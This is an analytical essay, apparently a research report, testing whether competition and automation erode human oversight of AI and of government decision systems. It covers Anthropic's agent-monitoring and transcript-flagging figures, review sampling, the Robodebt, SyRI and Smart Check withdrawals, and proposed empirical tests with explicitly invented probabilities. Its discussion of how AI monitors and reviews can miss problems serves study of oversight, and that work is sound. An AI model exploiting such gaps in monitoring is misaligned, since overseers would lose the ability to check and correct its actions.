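| Hours of other work | Hours of review | Review as a share of the total | Speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 1.11 times |
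| 4 | 1 | 20% | 1.25 times |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 2 times |
| 0.25 | 1 | 80% | 5 times |

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The team in the second row works twice as fast as it did before AI. A team that has gained less than that would speed up by less than 25 per cent if it dropped review, and it might well keep review to avoid releasing a serious flaw. The choice is much harder in the last row, where a rival without reviewers makes five changes in the time the team needs for one. The survival of human review in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against the claim, because the pressure to drop review should be greatest once AI is much better.

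AI may also reduce the time people need to spend on review. TokenFeed's *Claude now writes 90% of Anthropic's code*, a summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reports that an automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the problems that human reviewers missed. If people catch 80 problems out of 100, adding the AI reviewer would bring the total to nearly 87. A company's staff could then spend less time on review without letting more problems through, although they would depend on AI to find some of them.

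### What Anthropic counts

Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that observers disagree about what AI's role in AI research means. Some see it as a sign that full automation is coming and that people may find it harder to understand and control AI. Others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The companies' published figures are consistent with both views.

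Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported the following month. A June article in The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, gave a lower figure. Both figures measure Claude's share of the code, which doesn't determine how much of the code engineers read.

According to the same filing, Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Even if an engineer went from reviewing code for one hour a day in 2024 to eight hours a day now, each line would get less than a fifth of the review time it used to get. The amount of code is a crude measure of work, as Anthropic acknowledged in June about an earlier figure, but engineers are very unlikely to be reading most of this code as closely as they did in 2024.

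Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers research as well as code. It estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into categories, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how the company carries out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

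On this scale, AI leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. The rating doesn't measure whether those people notice mistakes or can get them corrected. The rise since February may also exaggerate how much working habits changed. If much of the work was already just below the boundary, a modest improvement in Claude would have moved it across all at once. No task had reached full autonomy by August.

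Anthropic's monitoring figures come closer to measuring oversight. One automated system checks what AI agents are about to do and can stop them. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or at least 21,000. Another system examines what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Human reviewers see the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000 of those flagged.

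Reading 50 transcripts a week may be enough if the system ranks them well, but reviewers can't judge the ranking from only the transcripts it gives them. To check it, they could also read 50 a week chosen at random from those it didn't flag. If one in 1,000 unflagged transcripts contained a serious problem, reviewers would have about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one within a year.

None of these figures isolates the effect of competition. Anthropic says it would expect the numbers to shift if AI companies coordinated on the pace of development, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed. This suggests that competition affects how the company works, but it is only an expectation, and Anthropic applies it to all its measurements, including how it divides its computing power.

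### What Google counts

In October 2026, about 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but "humans remain involved".

Anthropic and Google could be working in much the same way, even though Google's figure sounds like the opposite of Anthropic's 90 per cent. If an engineer describes a feature in two sentences and AI writes all the code, the change would raise Anthropic's figure because AI wrote it and Google's because a person steered it. The engineer might then approve the code without reading it. AI might make one of Google's remaining 12 per cent of changes alone, and a person might still check it carefully before release.

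Google's report also found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish. But in November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). By this he meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. If he is right, Google has benefited considerably from AI while people still steered or contributed to most code changes. That is evidence against the claim that companies must remove people to keep up, but only mild evidence, because nobody knows how fast Google would have advanced with less human involvement.

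### Programmers who stop approving each step

Customers of AI companies also decide how closely to check the AI's work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

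According to *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of another Anthropic study, users let Claude Code act without asking permission in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and the share rises as they gain experience. The longest sessions nearly doubled in length over three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was steady across model releases, which suggests that it came partly from users granting more independence, not only from better models.

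Users may have learned when they can trust Claude, or they may have become careless. Someone who stops approving each step can still watch the work and interrupt it. To find out whether competition matters, researchers could compare hobbyists with professionals who have the same experience and use the same model. If competition drives this shift away from checking, professionals in crowded markets should stop checking sooner and miss more mistakes when they do check.

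### More supervisors, possibly less supervision

In other industries, the Working Group on Generative AI and the Work of the Future at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found that workers were supervising automated systems more and spending less time operating processes by hand. Its April 2026 report, described in EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), covered more than 20 companies in four groups of industries. It found no consistent pattern in how the skills workers needed had changed.

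The study shows what jobs consist of, but not how much supervision each decision receives. Ten clerks might each handle 40 cases a day. If AI then handles 4,000 cases a day and all ten clerks become supervisors, their jobs consist entirely of supervision, but each has 400 cases a day to watch. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 72 seconds per case.

EconoTimes also describes a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi. They argue that people pay less attention when an agent keeps asking for their approval, and that long periods of automation may erode the skills they need to supervise the agent. Both problems could occur in a monopoly or a government office as easily as in a competitive market, so finding them would not show that competition was the cause.

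### When it makes sense to check less

A firm may have good reasons to reduce review even if no rival is pressing it. For a firm that cares only about money, the value of a check is

probability of a mistake × probability that the reviewer catches it × what the mistake would cost the firm

Suppose a check costs $5, a reviewer catches 80 per cent of mistakes, and each mistake does $400 of damage in total.

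| Situation | Decisions with a mistake | Part of the damage the firm pays for | Value of a check to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre AI, firm fully liable | 5% | $400 | $16.00 |
| Better AI, firm fully liable | 1% | $400 | $3.20 |
| Mediocre AI, others bear most of the damage | 5% | $100 | $4.00 |

The firm keeps reviewers only in the first case. In the second, a $5 check would prevent only $3.20 of damage on average, so dropping reviewers is reasonable for everyone. This may already be happening in AI research. The Next Web reports an internal Anthropic experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice matched the human researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. Researchers who trust Claude more because of results like these are not necessarily responding to competitive pressure.

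The third case is closer to what proponents fear, because the firm drops a check that would prevent $16 of damage for $5. But a monopoly would do the same, so the cause is weak liability. Competition can even make review more valuable to a firm, because customers who notice a mistake can take their future business elsewhere. The claim that competition removes oversight is therefore most plausible where customers can't see the mistakes or the mistakes harm someone else.

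### Klarna's customers and Utah's patients

Customers of Klarna, a Swedish payments company, could see how automation affected its service. In early 2024 Klarna announced that an AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats, doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. But it kept the assistant, which it said by November 2025 was doing the work of 853 staff.

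Klarna's change of course shows that a company in a competitive market can bring back human staff when it sees a commercial reason to. It is limited evidence about oversight, because the new staff talk to customers rather than review the AI's decisions. Customers can tell when a chat goes badly, but they seldom know whether a person reviewed a decision about their credit.

The rules of a state pilot in Utah reduce physicians' review of an AI's prescriptions in stages. Since October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions there without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards, and from then on physicians check a weekly sample.

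Human review per prescription falls steeply in this pilot, as the gradual disempowerment hypothesis predicts, but it falls in stages under conditions the state approved in advance, not because of pressure from competitors. The pilot is also an exception to Kulveit and colleagues' description of AI as working in a "regulatory vacuum" while employers of people face many rules.

Sampling can also preserve a good deal of control. If 2 per cent of prescriptions were wrong and physicians checked 20 a week, they would have a 33 per cent chance of seeing at least one wrong prescription in a given week and a 99 per cent chance over 12 weeks. One such case might reveal a software fault that affects many other patients, and correcting it would help all of them. The pilot would become evidence for gradual disempowerment if physicians found serious mistakes and the state could not restore the earlier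 reviews, or if states began relaxing their rules to compete for companies.

### A test with recruitment agencies

The claim has two parts that researchers can test separately. Oversight should weaken faster where competition is stronger, and firms that keep it should lose business to firms that don't. Recruitment agencies that use AI to screen job applicants would suit both tests. There are many of them, they compete for the same employers, and an employer who receives a good shortlist never learns which good applicants the AI rejected.

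For the first part, researchers could adapt the planted-error tests described earlier. They would send agencies applications from test applicants whose qualifications the AI is likely to misread, complain about the rejections, and record how often a person corrects the mistake. They should compare agencies that use the same AI. If competition reduces human oversight, the correction rate should fall faster in cities with many agencies than in cities with few.

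Such a study should start before AI does most of the screening, to provide a baseline. Staff surveys are a poor substitute because people can't report mistakes they failed to notice. This limitation applies to Anthropic (2025), which surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people about how AI was changing their work.

The second part is harder because agencies differ in quality. A well-run agency may keep its reviewers and also win more business for unrelated reasons, which would hide any business it lost by keeping them. A legal threshold could solve this problem. For example, a government might require a person to review every rejection, but only at agencies that had more than 40 employees in the year before it announced the rule. Using the earlier year prevents agencies from shrinking to escape the rule, and 40 should be a size at which no other law takes effect.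 Agencies with 41 to 50 employees would then have to keep reviewers, while otherwise similar agencies with 31 to 40 could drop them.

If each group has 150 agencies and the standard deviation of their five-year revenue growth is about 30 percentage points, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of ten points, or roughly 2 per cent a year. Employers might give more business to agencies with reviewers. Researchers should not adjust for that, because if the extra business paid for the review, the claim would be false in this market.

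The table gives invented probabilities for the possible results five years after AI can screen job applicants as well as a good recruiter for the same cost or less.

| Result | If competition strips out oversight | If it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the mechanism, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections fall faster in crowded markets, and agencies with reviewers lose business | 40% | 8% | 5 | 83% |
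| Only one of the two happens | 40% | 42% | 0.95 | 49% |
| Neither happens | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 29% |

Either result alone would be weak evidence because each has an ordinary explanation. Managers in crowded markets may cut human review because their competitors are doing it, even if they gain nothing from it. Agencies that are legally required to have reviewers may lose some business because complying with any legal requirement costs money, while people everywhere still correct mistakes as often as before.

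### How long competition should take

A proponent could reply that competition works slowly or through new firms. Established agencies might keep their reviewers and clients for years, until companies with hardly any staff enter the market. The comparison at the 40-employee threshold would leave out these newcomers because it includes only agencies that existed before the rule.

Researchers can allow for this by averaging the correction rate over the whole market and weighting each agency by its share of the business. Suppose the established agencies correct 80 per cent of mistakes throughout, but lose a fifth of the market to newcomers that correct 30 per cent. The average falls to

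0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 70 per cent

even though no agency has changed its practice. The fall in the American labour share followed a similar pattern, since Autor, Dorn and colleagues found that most of it came from sales moving between firms. The market average would show this kind of change, and the same average in places where the law requires all agencies to keep reviewers would provide a comparison.

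How long to wait depends on how large the disadvantage is supposed to be. The next table assumes that firms with and without strict oversight start with equal shares of the market, and that sales at the firms without it grow faster by a constant factor each year. It shows the market share left to the firms with strict oversight.

| Rivals' yearly growth advantage | Share after 2 years | Share after 5 years | Share after 10 years |
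|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49% | 48% | 45% |
| 10% | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| 30% | 37% | 21% | 7% |

If employing human reviewers creates a disadvantage that could make firms uncompetitive, it should be obvious within five years. A disadvantage of 2 per cent a year would be hard to see in market shares even after ten years, but if firms with human reviewers still have 45 per cent of the market by then, they can evidently afford the reviewers. Proponents who say after ten years that the harm has not shown up yet would have to mean a disadvantage too small to call "significant".

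Five years from the day AI can do the screening is a fair period for recruitment agencies. Two or three should be enough for programming tools and AI models, because many customers can switch supplier quickly and because Claude's estimated share of research leadership at Anthropic rose by about 25 percentage points in six months. Banks and hospitals may need longer because of licences and long contracts.

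The results would count against gradual disempowerment if, after those five years, agencies that had to keep human review had grown as fast as similar agencies that didn't, and people corrected mistakes as often in crowded markets as in others, with newcomers included. They would support the hypothesis if the agencies with reviewers had fallen at least ten percentage points behind and corrections had become much rarer where competition was strongest. A rise in the share of code that AI writes, even to 100 per cent, would not be evidence either way.

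## Government decision systems that were withdrawn

The delegation ratchet is the claim that decisions handed to machines are hard to take back. This may be harder for governments than for companies, which can hire human reviewers again if somebody still knows the work. The reasons Kulveit and colleagues give for governments to automate are also reasons not to go back. Software should cost less than officials in the long run, it doesn't challenge orders out of personal conviction, and a state that gives it up may fall behind its rivals.

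Governments have sometimes withdrawn automated decision systems. Australia ended an automated debt scheme in 2019, a Dutch court struck down the legal basis of a fraud-detection system in 2020, and Amsterdam abandoned a welfare algorithm in 2023. These cases are evidence against a ratchet, in which decisions handed to AI become hard to take back, only if the ratchet should have kept these systems in use.

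### Robodebt

Australia calculates benefits by the fortnight, but its tax office holds income figures for the whole year. A scheme to recover overpaid benefits, popularly known as Robodebt, therefore used income averaging. It divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as their earnings in every fortnight.

Averaging works for someone with a steady wage. But suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing, then loses her job and correctly receives A$600 a fortnight for the other half. Under a simplified benefit rule, payments fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. Averaging then produces a debt:

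- annual income: 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000
- average income: A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight
- benefit due at that income: A$600 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$150 a fortnight
- alleged debt: 13 × (A$600 − A$150) = A$5,850

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a Data Justice Lab study of cancelled systems, describes how the scheme shifted the burden of proof from the state to the people it targeted, so that someone who owed nothing would have had to prove it.

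According to *Accountability and justice*, which argued for a public inquiry, the government raised about A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against some 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. It pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

The Robodebt scheme began in July 2015, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going for three more years. Many people won their individual cases during that time. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued even though a tribunal repeatedly ruled against income averaging and several oversight agencies held inquiries. A researcher who measured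 only how often people got their debts corrected could have missed that the rule producing the debts stayed in place.

In November 2019, the Australian government conceded a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato had brought with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, and announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based even partly on averaging. Scott Morrison, then prime minister, apologised that June, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024).

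The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and made 57 recommendations. It found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on how to calculate income. Holmes called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", a description that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

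The November 2019 announcement required officials to have other evidence before they claimed a debt. The government could still use software to compare benefit records with tax records, so Australians got rid of an unlawful rule without taking the whole task back from machines.

### SyRI and the childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, opponents of SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication) won in court on grounds that could also apply to an accurate system. A law in force from 2014 let public bodies ask the social affairs minister to link their records and look for signs of fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. The software gave points for each risk indicator. Analysts at a government inspectorate checked for errors in cases that scored above a set threshold, and the minister could then report those people to the public bodies as worth investigating.

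Several civil society groups and two private individuals sued the Dutch state over SyRI, its fraud detection system, in March 2018, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. In February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled for the groups but found the individuals' claims inadmissible. The court held in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that the law failed to strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and respecting private life. The state had kept the risk model secret and did not tell people when it reported them. The judges wrote that it was hard to imagine any personal data that SyRI could not process. They found the analysts' check insufficient because nobody outside could verify how the final selection worked.

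The claimants had also argued that SyRI didn't catch fraud. The court replied that the state did not have to prove in advance that the system worked, and accepted that fighting fraud met a pressing social need. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* describes that last point as disappointing but calls the judgment a pioneering example of resistance to digital welfare systems.

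The case took just over 22 months from summons to judgment, and the court ordered the state to pay €3,250.51 in costs. The court struck down only the provisions on SyRI. Public bodies could still pool data to combat fraud under a neighbouring section of the same law, and the judges said using risk profiles was not unlawful in itself. They also declined to order the state to publish its risk models or destroy the data it had collected.

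The state lost little by giving up SyRI, because officials had seldom used it. They used SyRI or its precursors in 22 of 160 joint anti-fraud projects between 2008 and 2014. After the new law took effect, the government launched only five SyRI projects, all in districts it considered problem areas.

In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who received help with childcare costs. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of an investigation for MIT Technology Review, reports that the authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The demands for repayment put families into debt and pushed some into poverty.

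The algorithm was only part of the cause. Officials applied a rule under which a small error could cost parents a whole year's benefit, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it for years. Journalists, parents' lawyers and a few members of parliament forced the matter into the open. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

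NL Times' *Dutch gov't overambitious* (2024) reported that the tax authority had to compensate the parents but was not equipped to do so, because it had too few staff, complex rules and outdated computer systems. Undoing a system's decisions may take years of work by people who understand the cases, even if the system can be switched off in a day.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to learn from these failures. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model that would flag welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers were choosing which applications to investigate, and more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a higher share of real errors.

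Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, and its designers left out gender, nationality and age. An early version still wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. The designers gave different weights to the past cases in its training data, and the gap nearly disappeared.

In 2023 Amsterdam tested its welfare fraud model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than foreigners. It led to more investigations than before and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

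A council of welfare recipients and advocates called for an end to the project in March 2022, but the city went ahead. Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, stopped the pilot in late November 2023 because of its poor results, although the project team wanted about another year to improve the model. Lighthouse Reports thought the city could easily have fixed the excess of investigations by raising the score needed to flag someone. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

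After Amsterdam withdrew Smart Check, its AI system for evaluating welfare applications, caseworkers resumed the work. The city's own analysis found that the caseworkers were biased too, against women and Dutch nationals. When asked in March 2025 about using AI to evaluate welfare applications, city policy adviser Harry Bodaar said, "We're not going to do that anymore". The city still listed Smart Check as out of use in September 2025.

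Amsterdam still uses automation elsewhere. In September 2025 the municipality was using software that grants about 5 per cent of self-employed people's applications for support without an employee's involvement. Doubtful cases go to staff.

| System | Who forced the withdrawal | How long it took | What it cost the government | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Benefit recipients and their lawyers, after years of public criticism | About three years from the first heavy criticism | Claims worth A$1.73 billion and a class action settlement | Officials needed evidence beyond averaged income |
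| SyRI | Civil society groups and a trade union federation, in court | Just over 22 months from the summons | €3,250.51 in legal costs | Public bodies could still share data, but not through SyRI |
| Childcare risk profiles | Journalists, parents' lawyers and members of parliament | Six years of false accusations | Compensation for parents, and the government's resignation | A slow compensation scheme and a public register of algorithms |
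| Smart Check | The city official in charge, after a poor pilot | Months after the pilot began | About €535,000 | Caseworkers chose the cases again |

### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Redden and colleagues looked for more such cases in 2020 by asking experts and searching news stories and government documents. They found 61 automated systems that public bodies had paused, cancelled or banned: 33 in North America, 11 in Europe outside the United Kingdom, 10 in the United Kingdom and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. More than half were for policing and law. Another 12 were for welfare, mostly to detect fraud.

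Only 31 of the 61 cases involved systems that had gone into full use. Public bodies dropped three systems during development and nine after a pilot. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, mainly on facial recognition, that were probably in place before anyone had used the technology. The ratchet is about taking back what people have already handed over, so at most those 31 cases bear on it directly.

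Most cancellations had more than one cause.

| Factor in the decision | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical reporting in the media | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
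| Other | 5 |
| A company's decision to withdraw the product | 3 |

In 2020, after 11 years, the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen. Some withdrawals happened without a scandal. The German state of Baden-Württemberg asked outside experts to review a similar system it was testing and then decided against it.

The most common factor was officials' doubt that the systems worked, which better technology would weaken. If half of these systems ended partly because of that doubt, the list is a poor guide to what officials will do with systems that work well. Thirteen American cities banned facial recognition because of concerns about bias and inaccuracy, and a city with those concerns may change its mind when the technology improves. New Orleans banned its police from using facial recognition in 2020, then in 2022 allowed them to use it again for violent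 crimes.

### How many systems were there to cancel?

Whether 61 cancellations is a lot depends on how many systems governments tried. Redden and colleagues could not find that total because most of the governments they studied did not publish a register of their automated systems. Even a single system can take great effort to investigate. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes how reporters investigating Rotterdam's welfare algorithm got key information only because officials sent it by accident.

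The Netherlands has a public Algorithm Register, but it is far from complete. The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they used or had used. They named 433, of which only 5 per cent were in the register (*Focus on AI in central government*, 2024). The organisations were experimenting with 167 and regularly using 120, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024).

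The remaining 146 presumably include the systems that organisations had given up. The share of regularly used systems that organisations later dropped could be anywhere from zero, if all 146 were experiments that never entered regular use, to 55 per cent (146 out of 266), if all of them had once been in regular use. These totals are therefore compatible with almost any view of the ratchet.

Of the 55 entries in the Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam*, the city marked 41 as in use, 10 as out of use and 4 as in development. About a fifth of the systems it had tried or adopted were no longer running. But these ten include a tool for planning waste collection and a set of smart traffic lights as well as Smart Check, and the list doesn't include the reasons any of them ended.

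The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the full register entry for Smart Check, gives September 2023 as the end date but no reason. It still describes the model as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing cases, which is what the city had hoped before the pilot. A researcher relying on the register would conclude that Amsterdam had abandoned an accurate and fair system, and might count this as strong evidence against the ratchet.

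*Netherlands* (2026), a chapter on Dutch administrative law, notes that no national act defines an automated administrative decision. Two offices using the same software could therefore report different numbers of automated decisions.

A low rate of withdrawal would not show that people had lost control, because they often repair a system instead of withdrawing it. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reported weaknesses that included bias, unauthorised access and poor control over how the algorithms performed. The minister responsible promised to work with the agencies to fix them. Under benign automation, most good systems should also stay in use because nobody wants to remove them.

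### Whether the safeguards worked

One reading of these cases is that democracy worked. Reporters exposed false accusations, judges enforced the law, and Dutch ministers lost office. People without much money or influence defeated systems that their governments wanted to keep. Robodebt is the best example, since the Australian government gave up A$1.73 billion in claims. On this reading, automated government makes serious mistakes and corrects them under pressure, as any other government does.

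The record supports much of this. Redden and colleagues found that 18 of the 31 cancellations after full use followed a government review or a legal challenge, and 17 involved critical media coverage. They also found that challenging a system already in use takes a lot of work and resources. Hundreds of thousands of Australians received false debts while lawyers and reporters were doing that work. In the Netherlands, a court that should have protected parents upheld the rule that ruined them.

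Proponents of gradual disempowerment can accept all of this, because their claim is about what happens once institutions no longer need people, and in each of these cases people still did the correcting. If AI came to do most of the work of courts and newspapers too, the same safeguards might be weaker. Past successes can't rule that out, but they provide a baseline. Opponents of SyRI and Robodebt needed two or three years, and future campaigners against a harmful system should need no longer. If similar campaigns take eight years in the 2030s, that would suggest the safeguards have weakened.

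### Systems that work and are hard to replace

A system should be hardest to withdraw when it is accurate, it handles most of the work, and the people who used to do that work have left. None of these systems is known to have met all three conditions. Robodebt was widely used but inaccurate. SyRI's opponents won without having to prove it inaccurate, but officials could easily manage without it. Smart Check was no better than the caseworkers, who were still there to take over.

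The withdrawals are therefore about equally likely whether or not the ratchet is real. Suppose governments would have a 90 per cent chance of withdrawing some rarely used or visibly faulty systems with a ratchet, and a 95 per cent chance without one. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95, and someone who began at even odds would still think there was a 49 per cent chance that the ratchet is real.

A successful system would be harder to give up. Imagine a benefits office where 400 clerks each decide 100 claims a month. It adopts an accurate AI system and, after some years, employs only 60 clerks. A court then orders it to have people decide every claim. The 60 clerks can handle 6,000 of the 40,000 claims that arrive each month. If the office can recruit and train 20 clerks a month, it needs 17 months to return to 400, and by then 306,000 claims are waiting. The minister might well ask the court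 for more time, or ask parliament to change the law.

An agency would also lose the knowledge of how to do a task by hand as its staff left. NL Times reported in 2024 that the Dutch tax authority would have to replace almost half its employees within five years, partly because of retirement. At that rate, about a quarter of the people who had once done a task by hand would remain after ten years.

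Such dependence is probably still rare. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that AI was not yet widely used in central government and that 88 per cent of the organisations had three or fewer systems. The ratchet has had few chances to operate, so the lack of recorded cases so far is only weak evidence against it.

### A rate that would count

A useful test would track attempts to withdraw accurate, widely used systems and record how many of those attempts last. A system would qualify if it had made or prepared at least 80 per cent of the decisions of its kind for three years, and if independent experts who decided a random sample of cases again found it at least as accurate as trained staff. An attempt would be a formal order from a minister, legislature, elected council or court to return those decisions to people. The reason might be that citizens wanted a human hearing, the supplier had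 raised its price, or the system was too secretive, as with SyRI.

Researchers would check three years later which of three things had happened:

- people were making at least 80 per cent of the decisions, without another automated system preparing them;
- the agency had swapped the system for a different one;
- the agency had resumed automation after a period of human decisions, or had never carried out the order.

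A list of cancelled systems doesn't separate lasting reversals from other withdrawals, because it usually records the cancellation and not what happened afterwards. Amsterdam, for example, stopped using a tool called the Fraud Scorecard to assess welfare applicants. If its later system, Smart Check, had succeeded, the city would only have replaced one scoring system with another.

The test needs data from several countries. If 200 systems qualified and governments tried to withdraw 2 per cent of them each year, there would be 40 attempts in ten years. The success rate would have a standard error of about eight percentage points, small enough to distinguish a rate of 20 per cent from one of 50. To have results by the end of 2036, researchers could include only attempts made by the end of 2033 on systems widely used by 2030, so they would probably have fewer than 40.

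The probabilities in the table are invented, but they suggest how much each result might matter.

| Share of attempts that last three years | Chance with a ratchet | Chance without one | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a ratchet, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 15% | 60% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Between 20% and 50% | 40% | 30% | 1.33 | 57% |
| 20% or less | 45% | 10% | 4.5 | 82% |

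Governments also struggle to leave ordinary suppliers and replace old computer systems, so a low success rate in withdrawing decision systems could reflect a problem much older than AI. Researchers should compare these withdrawals with attempts to bring outsourced services back under public control. They should also compare agencies that kept enough trained staff with agencies that didn't. If losing those staff makes delegation hard to reverse, the agencies that lost them should fail more often.

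Officials may avoid ordering withdrawals that they expect to fail, which would make the success rate look too high. An agency could reduce this bias by choosing a few of its offices at random each year, switching off the system there for a month and having staff decide the cases. The growth of the backlog and the number of mistakes would show how dependent the agency had become before a real withdrawal was needed.

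The results would count against the ratchet (the idea that decisions handed to automated systems are hard to take back), and so against gradual disempowerment, if at least half of the attempts to withdraw accurate, widely used systems left people making the decisions three years later. They would count in favour if no more than a fifth did, and if attempts to take back outsourced services succeeded much more often than attempts to withdraw these systems. Another list of cancelled systems would not settle the question unless it also counted the systems still running and recorded what replaced the cancelled ones.

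## Whether governments still follow their citizens

Robodebt's victims could vote against the government, sue it and embarrass it, and the government depended on people like them for taxes, staff and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence has given even harsh rulers a reason to educate people and grant them rights. If AI made a state less dependent on its citizens, it could ignore voters or roll back civil liberties with fewer consequences.

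No government yet relies mainly on revenue from AI. The closest existing evidence of how a state behaves when it has little need for its people's work comes from governments that have relied on oil revenue for decades.

### States that live on oil

Rent, in economics, is income from owning something scarce, such as an oil field. The economist Hazem Beblawi and the political scientist Giacomo Luciani developed the theory of the rentier state in a book they edited in 1987. According to Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, such a state meets four conditions:

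- rent dominates the economy;
- much of the rent comes from abroad;
- only a few people produce it, and everyone else distributes or spends it;
- the government is its main recipient.

The Arab oil states of the 1980s met all four. Oil supplied more than 90 per cent of their government revenue, but no more than 2 or 3 per cent of their workers produced or distributed it. Luciani called such states allocative because they hand out wealth, unlike productive states, which have to tax what their people make.

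Governments funded by oil could be generous. Kuwait's government bought land from leading families at prices that bore little relation to market value. Schools and health care were free or very cheap, and most citizens who wanted a government job got one. Beblawi argued that because people paid almost no tax, they demanded much less of a say in politics. Living comfortably with little political influence is close to relative disempowerment. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) draw the same analogy with AI, but they write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Beblawi's description of the Gulf states contradicts this and is more useful for thinking about AI.

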